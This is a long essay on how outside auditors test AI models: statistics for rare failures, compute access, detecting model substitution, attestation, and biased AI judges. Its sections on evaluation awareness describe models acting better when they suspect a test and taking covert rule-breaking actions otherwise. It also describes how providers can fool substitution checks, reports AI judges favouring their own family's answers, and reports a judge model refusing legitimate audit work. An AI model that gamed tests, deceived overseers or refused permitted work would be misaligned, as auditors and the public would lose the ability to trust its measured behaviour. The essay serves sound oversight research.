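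Outsiders can try the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of predictions from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of OpenAI's real rates. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agent tasks, which these old and mostly short chats hardly cover. An outside auditor can therefore estimate rare chat failures roughly, but has no good public sample for agents. The auditor must also take the accuracy figures on trust, since only OpenAI could compare the predictions with its private data.

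A sample of ordinary use, however large, cannot set a limit on what an attacker can do. Suppose that one phrasing in ten million defeats a model's safeguards. Ordinary customers would almost never type it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and post it online. In a public contest that the security company Gray Swan held with AISI in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The success rate of about 3% applies to those participants under the contest's rules. It can't be used to estimate how often customers would encounter a failure, and a more skilled attacker might exceed it.

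Simply repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a harmful response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any trick to get around their safeguards. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 attempts at every request, with some randomness in the answers, Llama had responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. The two models looked equally safe in the small test but clearly different in the large one, so a limit on runs can also affect which developer's model looks better.

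### Error bars for related questions

When a test does find failures, the auditor should report a margin of error around the failure rate. For *n* independent questions with pass-or-fail answers and an average score *s*, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), and a 95% margin is 1.96 times that. With no failures, *s*(1 − *s*) is zero, so the formula gives a margin of zero and makes the test look perfectly precise. The rule of three avoids that mistake. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the standard formula for any test with fewer than a few hundred questions.

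Test questions are also often related. A reading test may ask 15 questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a correction from the social sciences that treats each group of related questions as a cluster:

clustered error = √(ordinary error² + (1/*n*²) × the sum, over every pair of different questions in the same cluster, of (first score − *s*) × (second score − *s*))

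The sum counts each pair in both orders. If two questions in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, the product for that pair is usually positive and the error grows. If results within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary formula is about right.

On DROP, a reading test, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points, about three times as large, when accounting for clusters of related questions. Because precision improves only with the square root of the number of questions, a hypothetical test of 9,622 questions with that much overlap would be about as precise as one with 1,030 independent questions.

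Clusters matter even more in adversarial testing, where testers often produce thousands of prompts by rewording a few ideas. Suppose an auditor writes 3,000 attacks and has a program reword each one 100 times. If all 300,000 prompts fail to break the model, the rule of three seems to give an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate. But if the rewordings of an attack always succeed or fail together, the auditor really has 3,000 results, and the bound is 1 in 1,000. Running the same prompt again shows how much the model's answers vary but doesn't test new situations, so a developer that offers unlimited repeats of a fixed set of questions is offering less than it seems.

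### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

Few auditors can afford 300,000 agent runs, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from fewer. A prompt that draws a harmful answer once in every 5,000 attempts is still dangerous, but a single test would almost certainly show only a refusal. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures each prompt's probability *p* of producing the harmful answer and how this probability grows among the most dangerous prompts.

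They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the small values. They then take the ten prompts with the highest scores and fit a straight line:

ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

Here ψ is the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. An auditor who tests 1,000 prompts can observe the most dangerous of them, then extend the fitted line to forecast the most dangerous in 100,000.

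To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small sets of prompts and compared them with the results for sets of up to 90,000. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all their tests of the single most dangerous prompt, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time.

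An error of a factor of ten is good for such a long extrapolation but too large for some decisions, because the true rate could be 1 in 1,000 when the forecast is 1 in 10,000. Jones and colleagues also assumed that future prompts would resemble the test prompts, and they did not study attackers who change tactics in response to the model. Most of their experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This takes little compute for an auditor who can see the probabilities the model assigns to words. An auditor who sees only finished answers has to estimate each probability by running the same prompt repeatedly, and collecting 100 answers for each of 1,000 prompts takes 100,000 runs.

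Access to a model's internals can reduce the number of runs a test needs. To estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request, Angell and colleagues alter its internal activations so that harmful answers become common, sample from the altered version, and then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer runs. A developer that refuses this access therefore makes the test longer and more expensive.

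*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and the model's answers. It keeps the prompts that produce the worst behaviour, generates similar ones, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The method could measure extremely long answers with as few as 200 runs. But a program assembles the prompts from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

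### How the developer controls the volume

Most AI companies cap how many requests an account can send per minute. An auditor needs about three and a half days to send 300,000 short requests at 60 a minute, and three weeks at 10 a minute. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that such limits may prevent outsiders from getting statistically significant results. A cap weakens the auditor's conclusion even if the developer set it only to protect its servers. An auditor who opens extra accounts to get around the cap risks a ban.

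Discounts also make evaluators dependent on the developer. A 50% discount on 300,000 agent tasks at $1.84 each would be worth $276,000, and few evaluators could replace that money if the developer withdrew the discount. Free credits create the same dependence and are also a form of payment.

The release date often limits the test more than money does. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists published testing periods, which miclchen collected with an AI model and spot-checked. METR had three weeks for GPT-5 in 2025. In 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for eight days, and AISI had three working days for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too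 long to develop. The list leaves out the many tests whose length nobody published, so it does not show what is typical. But three days is too short for METR's process, which takes one to two weeks.

Even testing 20 days before release may come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, argued that a capable misaligned model would do harm "during training or internal evals already", according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The July attack on Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's own tests, supports this view. Testing during training would also let evaluators prepare their methods earlier. But testing ten successive versions costs ten times as much as testing one, and results from an early version may not hold for the final model.

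Developers also decide whether the auditor gets a version without safeguards. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 1% of attack attempts, and a separate filter independently blocks 99% of those answers. An auditor testing the complete system would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Without the filter, the auditor would need about 300. The auditor should still test the complete system, because that is what customers use.

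### Quotas, public computers and copies held elsewhere

An auditor could get its runs from a source that the developer cannot cut off, and there are several ways to arrange this.

| Arrangement | Who sets the number of runs | What the developer still controls | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed quota | The contract | The servers, and so the speed in practice | Enforcing the promise |
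| Public compute | A public body | Access to any model it has not released | Closed models do not run on it |
| Copy held by a third party | The auditor and the holder | Whether to hand over the copy, unless the law requires it | Theft of the model, and the cost of hardware |

A guaranteed quota is the easiest option to adopt. Before testing starts, the contract would fix the number of runs, the minimum speed, the price and the period, and the developer could not reduce them in response to the auditor's findings. Speed matters as much as the total number of runs, because an auditor would have to run about 450 one-hour agent tasks at once to finish 300,000 within 20 business days, or four weeks of running around the clock. The developer could still slow its servers and blame a fault, so the auditor should publish how many of the promised runs it received.

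A large agent test at $552,000 costs only about 1% of the $50 million that Hugging Face gives as the low end for training an advanced model. Developers can still fairly object that computing power is scarce just before a release, when their own staff need it too. If the developer pays for the quota, it should pay in advance or through a common fund.

Publicly funded computers help most with models that anyone can download. A university with time on a national supercomputer can test these models as often as its allocation allows, without asking the developer. For a closed model, an auditor can use public money to buy runs at the standard price, but the developer still sets the usage limits.

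A copy of the model held by a third party, such as a national laboratory, would give the auditor the most freedom, because the developer could not slow the tests, withdraw credits or watch which attacks the auditor tried. But somebody would have to buy and run the hardware, keep the copy up to date, and guard files that thieves and foreign governments would want. Secure computing systems that let an auditor use a model without seeing its weights might reduce the risk of theft. Charnock and colleagues caution that these systems probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large tests, and that one kind requires every party to be online at once. With that kind, a developer could stop the test by disconnecting.

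For most models, it would probably be enough to guarantee the auditor a quota of runs and publish any shortfall. Giving the auditor a separate copy of the model is expensive and risky, but it is easier to justify for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because a test that the developer can cut short is least useful there.

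## Whether the system tested is the system in use

An auditor can pay for 300,000 runs and learn nothing about a product if a different model answers the prompts. The auditor reaches a closed model by sending text to an endpoint, an internet address that connects to the developer's computers, which generate the answer. The reply includes a model name, but the company supplies that name and the auditor cannot check it directly. If the company serves a different model or version from the one it names, researchers call this model substitution.

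Most studies of substitution concern resellers, which can save money by serving a cheap model under an expensive one's name. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that a developer under audit could also gain from substitution, because the most commercially useful version of a model may not be the one that does best in the audit. For example, a chatbot that refuses requests often enough to pass safety tests may annoy customers.

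### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a check that needs only the text of the answers. The auditor sends the same prompts to the suspect endpoint and to a reference copy, such as published weights that the auditor runs itself. Since a model's answers vary, the auditor collects several to each prompt from both sources and measures how far apart the two collections are:

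distance = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two

Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy. The version that worked best measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average. Ignoring a rescaling step, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0 if answers from different sources also match at 12 on average, and 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6 if they match at only 9.

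Chance alone can produce a distance above zero. To account for this, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate the distance, repeating the process perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the original one, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues compared original models with altered ones, using ten answers to each of 25 prompts. Some of the altered models had been quantized, meaning their numbers were stored less precisely to save memory. The test's median power, or chance of detecting an alteration, was 77.4%. It always detected swaps between unrelated models, but detected some swaps within Meta's Llama family only about three-quarters of the time.

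In tests of 31 commercial endpoints at which nine companies served Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. This does not prove that Perplexity had swapped the model, because compression, changed settings or faulty software can also shift the answers.

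One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, a provider whose endpoints all passed the test. Gao and colleagues disclosed this and stated that no provider had seen the work before publication. They also released their code and data, so a sceptical reader can repeat the test on Together AI, which is better protection than disclosure alone.

### What the comparison misses

A provider that expects an audit can defeat this kind of test. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined several ways to do so.

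- **Mixing.** The provider sends most requests to the real model and the rest to a cheaper one. When a compressed model supplied 20% of the answers, the comparison did no better than chance. For some smaller models, it usually missed the compression even without mixing.
- **Spotting the auditor.** The provider recognises likely test prompts and sends only those to the real model. The auditor's answers are then genuine, and no analysis of them can reveal what customers receive.
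- **Withholding information.** The probabilities a model assigns to each word give a much stronger signal than finished text, but the provider can simply stop supplying them.

Asking a model to identify itself also works poorly. When Cai and colleagues used a hidden instruction to tell three non-Llama models that they were Llama, the models' answers about their identity became much less reliable.

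The number of prompts also limits the test. Suppose two versions behave identically on 99% of prompts. A test with 25 randomly chosen prompts has a 78% chance of including none on which they differ. Collecting more answers to each prompt does not change this. A developer could change how a model responds to one kind of dangerous request and still pass a comparison based on encyclopedia articles.

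Honest providers can also fail these tests. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to models on several services with deliberate randomness turned off, and the output never exactly matched that of their own copies of the same models. *AgentProv* (2026) adds that providers often give a model hidden instructions, which can make an honest provider fail a text-based test. It proposes comparing which tools an AI agent chooses to use, since the instructions may affect those choices less.

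Newer tests are cheaper but have similar weaknesses. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to make simple choices, such as picking a random number, because models differ in which answers they give most often. With five such prompts and 250 requests, costing less than five cents, their test detected most swaps among 16 models. But for some models it also flagged a small change in settings, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest provider could recognise the prompts.

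All these tests need a trustworthy reference, and for a closed model only the developer can supply one. The auditor can still check whether two of the developer's endpoints agree. It could open an ordinary account under another name, if the terms allow, and compare the answers with those from the account the developer set up for the audit. For an unreleased model, it could save the answers it gets during the audit and compare them with the released model's answers on launch day. If the answers differ, the auditor knows something has changed, though the developer may have a good explanation.

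Buying access from an unofficial reseller is a poor way for an auditor to avoid relying on the developer, because the reseller may supply a different model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services used in 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed an identity check. On a test of medical knowledge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions correctly through the official service but about 37% through the resellers. Measured harmfulness was sometimes lower than through the official service and sometimes nearly double, so an auditor who used these resellers could wrongly clear a developer or blame it for another model's failures.

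### The Llama 4 model on LMArena

Researchers needed no statistics to uncover the best-known case of a developer submitting one version for testing and releasing another. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it promoted the model's second-place score on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two AI systems and vote for the better one. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers then noticed in Meta's small print that it had submitted an "experimental chat version", which it had optimised for conversation and which the public could not use.

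A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" and had now released its open version for developers to adapt. Meta had disclosed the difference, and The Verge reported that the submission did not explicitly break LMArena's rules. LMArena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It also promised to change its policies and released more than 2,000 of the contests for the public to inspect.

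LMArena then added the public version of Maverick, which ranked 32nd, 30 places below the submitted version, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported. That gap exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models had nearly the same score. The submitted version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, which voters seem to have liked. LMArena's correction for length and formatting moved that version only from second place to fifth, so it would not have shown readers how the public version would rank.

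Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had also said that he had almost nothing to do with the Llama project after its first release, so he may not have seen this himself. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions.

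LMArena could correct its ranking within days because anyone could download the ordinary model. An evaluator that tests a model before its release has nothing to compare it with, so it should report the exact version it tested and warn that nobody has yet matched that version to the product. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the developer built it. Developers could do this now, but if only they can check the identifier, nobody else can use it to confirm that the product is the version tested.

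### Who had seen the FrontierMath problems

Even if the developer serves the right model, that model may have already seen the test questions. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to measure AI systems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a record score on it for its o3 model, and it later emerged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

The nonprofit Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch AI remained free to test any model and publish the results, so OpenAI had no control over Epoch AI's conclusions. But OpenAI did have the kind of advance knowledge that can make a score meaningless.

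The contract also limited what Epoch AI could say about the arrangement. In a reply under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI admitted that it should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems, and said that OpenAI had only verbally agreed not to train on the material. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged the mistakes and promised future contributors clearer information about funding and access.

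OpenAI has denied using the problems to guide the development of o3, and no public evidence shows that it did. But a promise not to train on test questions would still leave a developer other ways to benefit from them. The developer might try ten versions of a model and release the one that scores best, or adjust how long a model works on a problem until the score rises.

The holdout set, for which Epoch AI planned 50 problems, allows a partial check. If a model does much better on problems whose solutions the developer has seen than on the holdout problems, the developer's access may be the reason. But a score of 25% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the check would miss a modest advantage.

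Epoch AI states in its current description of FrontierMath that OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the problems. Comparisons between OpenAI's models and its rivals' therefore need particular care. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Keeping all but 12 of the 338 problems private makes them harder to train on, but it probably delayed the discovery of some of those errors because few outsiders could check the answers.

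### Secrets on both sides

A developer can see an auditor's questions because every prompt reaches its servers. The makers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, tested o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and withheld their fully private set. Some developers offer not to store certain customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues did not know whether evaluators received this option and doubted that anyone could verify it.

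Bucknall and colleagues describe a conflict that affects both parties. Let *P* be the information a party wants to keep private and *R* the information it requires from the other party, with *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅

The evaluator needs some things the owner wants to hide, such as the model's weights, its training data or a version without safeguards. The evaluator, in turn, wants to hide its test questions from the owner. The owner has little need to see them, but it has a fair reason to check that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and protecting the model from theft. If it checks by watching the evaluator's activity, it sees the questions anyway.

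Evaluators want to keep test questions secret mainly so that the developer cannot prepare for them. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, such as those government experts write to test knowledge of weapons.

However, keeping the auditor's methods secret can limit how much the developer helps. After reviewing an early audit by METR's predecessor, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can offer much of that help by giving the evaluator more information and access, although the evaluator may then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows. Their answer seems right for an audit, and the auditor can explain its methods once the results are final.

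A neutral intermediary could hold both the model and the questions, run the test and tell each side only what it needs to know. The developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Sealed hardware might replace the intermediary in part.

### Attestation step by step

With attestation, a chip produces signed evidence of which software it is running. The evidence depends on hashes, short strings of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single number in a model's weights produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work out the weights from the hash. Cai and colleagues describe how to build an endpoint that uses attestation with chips that Intel, AMD and Nvidia already sell.

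| Step | What happens | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The main processor starts a sealed virtual machine, whose memory the server's owner cannot read or change, and connects it securely to a protected AI chip | The chips are of a type that supports this |
| Measurement | The processor hashes the software that starts the machine. That software then checks the disk, which holds the program that runs the model | The hash matches the one the auditor calculates from the published software |
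| Weights | The program hashes the model's weights before using them | The hash matches the published model or, for a closed model, the hash recorded in an earlier test |
| Connection | The program creates a secret key inside the sealed machine and a matching public key | The auditor's connection uses that public key, so another server cannot answer in its place |
| Signature | The processor signs a report containing the measurement | The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer |

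The auditor does not need to see a closed model's weights. If the endpoint the auditor tested and the endpoint customers use report the same hash, they run the same model. The sealed machine can also protect the auditor's questions if the published program does not store them or pass them on.

Figuera (2026) argues in *Notarized Agents* that an AI agent's operator should not sign the record of what the agent did. Attestation applies a similar principle to the developer, because the auditor relies on a signature that depends on the chip's manufacturer. But the developer usually still controls the building where the chip sits, and so has physical access to it. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with such access could extract the signing keys from recent Intel and AMD processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Housing the servers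 with an outside company, under inspection, would make it harder for a developer to cheat this way.

Attestation has several other limits. Somebody has to read the software to confirm that it does what it should, and developers may not want to publish it. Filters and hidden instructions may run on machines that the attestation does not cover. A developer could also send the auditor to a sealed server and its customers to an ordinary one, unless the customers' own software checks for attestation on every connection. Any update changes the hash, so an auditor can tell that a developer has altered the model but not whether the change matters.

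The slowdown seems manageable. When Cai and colleagues ran a small model on one Nvidia chip with 64 requests at once, the protection slowed its output by about 3% and lengthened the wait for the first word of each answer by about 16%. The largest models run on many chips together, so the slowdown may differ for them. Developers' reluctance is the greater obstacle, since few of them gain anything from proving to outsiders what they run.

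Mathematical proofs could in principle replace trust in a chip, but they have been far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one answer from a small image-recognition model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the work by checking only some requests. This should be enough to catch a provider that cheats to save money, because it has to cheat on a substantial share of its requests. That reasoning applies better to a reseller than to a developer under audit, which might need to cheat only during the test.

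For now, evaluators mostly have to combine weaker protections. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend sealed hardware with legal agreements and work on the developer's premises, which they considered the best format but not yet feasible. METR's team now works inside Anthropic, where it can ask engineers which version customers receive and look for records that confirm the answer. This evidence is stronger than a label but weaker than a matching hash. A scheme that grades evidence, as Ghanem and Al-Bander's does, could record the difference.

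### Models that recognise a test

A matching hash shows that the auditor has the right model, but the same model may behave differently during a test. The usual comparison is with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, detected official emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and the engine's running time. The rest of the time, it made the emission controls less effective. An inspector who compared the software in the test car with the software in a customer's car would have found no difference.

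Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI model may learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, because its training data include many descriptions of AI tests and its training rewards good behaviour in situations that resemble them. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

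In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to classify them. The score was how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. Both did better on agent tasks than on chats, which is a concern because agents can do more damage.

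That experiment shows that models can recognise tests when asked to, but not that they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied both in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The models they tested often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be under evaluation. When the researchers changed that reasoning to make a model more convinced it was being tested, it took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and when they made it less convinced, it took more.

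Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, reports that in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model remarked that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity that were linked to this suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. An auditor would need access to the model's internals to run this experiment.

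A test can be misleading if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it believes the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of an auditor's 1,000 runs, the auditor will see about two failures and report a rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true figure. If it suspects a test every time, the auditor will see no failures. Using the rule of three, the auditor would then estimate that the failure rate is below 0.3%, and running the same test a million times would lower that limit without correcting the error.

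Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 because of this problem. According to Anthropic's system card, the model often said in Apollo's first tests that it thought it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic told readers not to treat Apollo's testing as evidence either way.

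Apollo was right to withhold a conclusion, as an accountant with inadequate evidence would. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 anyway, and no rule required it to wait until an outside evaluator could reach a conclusion.

A model's remarks are also an incomplete measure of whether it suspects a test, because it may not write its suspicion down. A developer that trained its model to stop making such remarks might remove the evidence without removing the suspicion. Recognition can also bias results in the other direction, because a model that believes a scenario is fictional may do things it would not do to real people. This was one of the uncertainties after AISI's test in July.

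### Realistic tests and the developer's data

The obvious remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use, but this is hard to do with invented material. Test writers tend to produce tidy tasks, companies with no history and incriminating emails that are implausibly easy to find. Real work includes spelling mistakes, half-finished files and long conversations that change subject.

Real conversations lack many of the signs that a system is being tested. When OpenAI's researchers replayed past ChatGPT conversations with a new model, each prompt came from a customer who wanted an answer, so nothing in it came from a tester. But outsiders can rarely get such data, especially for agent tasks, where a realistic test also needs an organisation's files and software.

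An auditor that uses the developer's data to keep the model from recognizing a test has to trust the developer's choice of which data to provide. Suppose that a million conversations include 200 in which the model failed seriously. If the developer removes those 200 before the auditor draws its sample, even a random sample will miss the situations that matter most. The removal might be innocent, for example if a privacy filter excludes conversations about health or crime.

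The auditor can make such selection harder. Before the auditor draws a sample, the developer could give it a hash of the complete list of conversations, so that the auditor would notice if the developer later removed any. The auditor would then choose the sample at random and compare the length of the list with the developer's billing records. To protect privacy, the auditor could send its own program to a sealed computer that holds the conversations and receive only the results. The developer could still hide conversations, but it would have to falsify both the list and the billing records.

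Large customers, such as banks and hospitals, may also keep their own records of what they asked a model and what it did. They could let an auditor test on these records without the developer's permission, if their contracts and the privacy of the people involved allowed it. The developer would not have chosen the records, but they would cover only the organisations that agreed to take part, and would include few of the people who use a chatbot at home or attack it on purpose.

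## When the auditor's own tools are AI models

Even if an auditor gets 300,000 answers from the right model, reading them at a minute each would take one person two and a half working years, so auditors increasingly have one AI model write the test prompts and another grade the answers. The most capable models for both jobs usually come from the company under audit or one of its rivals.

Using AI models as audit tools creates two dangers. A tool may favour its maker, for example by grading that company's models too leniently. It may also have the same blind spots as the audited model, and so pass the answers the auditor most needs to catch. Favouritism resembles an ordinary conflict of interest. Shared blind spots can spoil an audit even if nobody has a stake in the result, and the professional codes, which deal with people and money, don't cover them.

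### Petri and its maintainers

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, now a leading tool for automated audits. An "auditor" model receives a short instruction, invents a scenario and simulates everything the model under test interacts with, including the user and any software tools. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or flattery. Anthropic has used Petri on every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

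In May 2026, Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said this would help keep Petri independent of any AI developer, so that others would accept its results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with AISI's red team. This version includes more than 170 starting scenarios and works with Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which examines one chosen behaviour in more depth.

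The handover took the code out of Anthropic's control, and anyone can inspect it. But Petri still needs models to act as auditor and judge. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic conceded at Petri's launch that the judge often had the same underlying model as the system under test and might inherit subtle biases. An auditor who uses Claude to judge Claude still has this problem, no matter who maintains the software.

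Petri's scores also depend heavily on how the auditor sets it up. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used it to test whether models would cheat on impossible coding tasks, scoring them from 1 to 10. Giving the auditor model a real codebase for inspiration cut the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing of auditor and target. In another, giving it records of the target's past behaviour raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1, and a short description of the test those records came from produced most of that increase. The researchers found no consistent effect on two other behaviours. A developer that chose the settings could therefore make its model appear to cheat much less without changing the model, so an auditor should fix the settings in advance and publish them.

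Slater and colleagues also had trouble getting commercial models to do the work. Claude Sonnet 5, their first judge, refused so often that they replaced it with three open models from families they were not otherwise using. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted as the auditor, filters blocked some requests as a possible cybersecurity risk. Such filters have a sensible purpose, but they give the model's maker, which may have a stake in the result, some control over the auditor's methods.

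### Models that favour their own answers

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) is the early study that most later work builds on. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then compared the summaries without knowing who had written them, and tended to prefer their own. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. As the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better, the models preferred it more strongly. When the summaries were labelled, swapping the labels reversed the GPT models' preferences on one of two sets of articles, so that they favoured whichever summary carried their own name.

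However, a good model may be right to prefer its own answer, and a poor judge may pick a wrong answer because it cannot tell the difference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated confusion from bias using questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. They replaced that answer with an equally bad one from another model and asked the judge again. If the judge favored the substitute just as much, it was confused rather than biased. When they repeated four earlier studies, this confusion accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference they measured, and about half the results lost statistical significance.

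The remaining bias can still affect an audit. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared different judges' verdicts on the same answers, so answer quality could not explain the differences. Across 9,312 judgements, all four model families tested got more support from a judge in their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Much of this seemed to reflect familiarity, since judges also favoured text that was easier for them to predict. Those were older open models, but *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026) found a similar pattern among eight judges of medical answers. Judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than other judges did.

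AI judges can differ widely on questions of safety. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle psychological distress, a Gemini judge gave its own answers an average score of 4.14, while judges from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the same answers 3.16. The Gemini judge also marked 9.7% of replies to people in crisis as failures, while the Claude judge marked 30.8%. Some of the difference may be due to general leniency rather than favouritism, but a developer allowed to choose the judge would still gain from choosing a lenient one.

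Other researchers have found little or no favouritism. In *DistressBench* (2026), excluding the judge that belonged to a model's own family made no material difference to any of the 25 models' results. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a Claude judge was slightly stricter with its own answers. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found modest leniency within families, but not enough to change the ranking. *Play Favorites* (2025) reported self-bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the small Llama 3 8B underrated its own work. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction and has to measure each judge's bias on the task it will be used for.

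### Models that favour their makers

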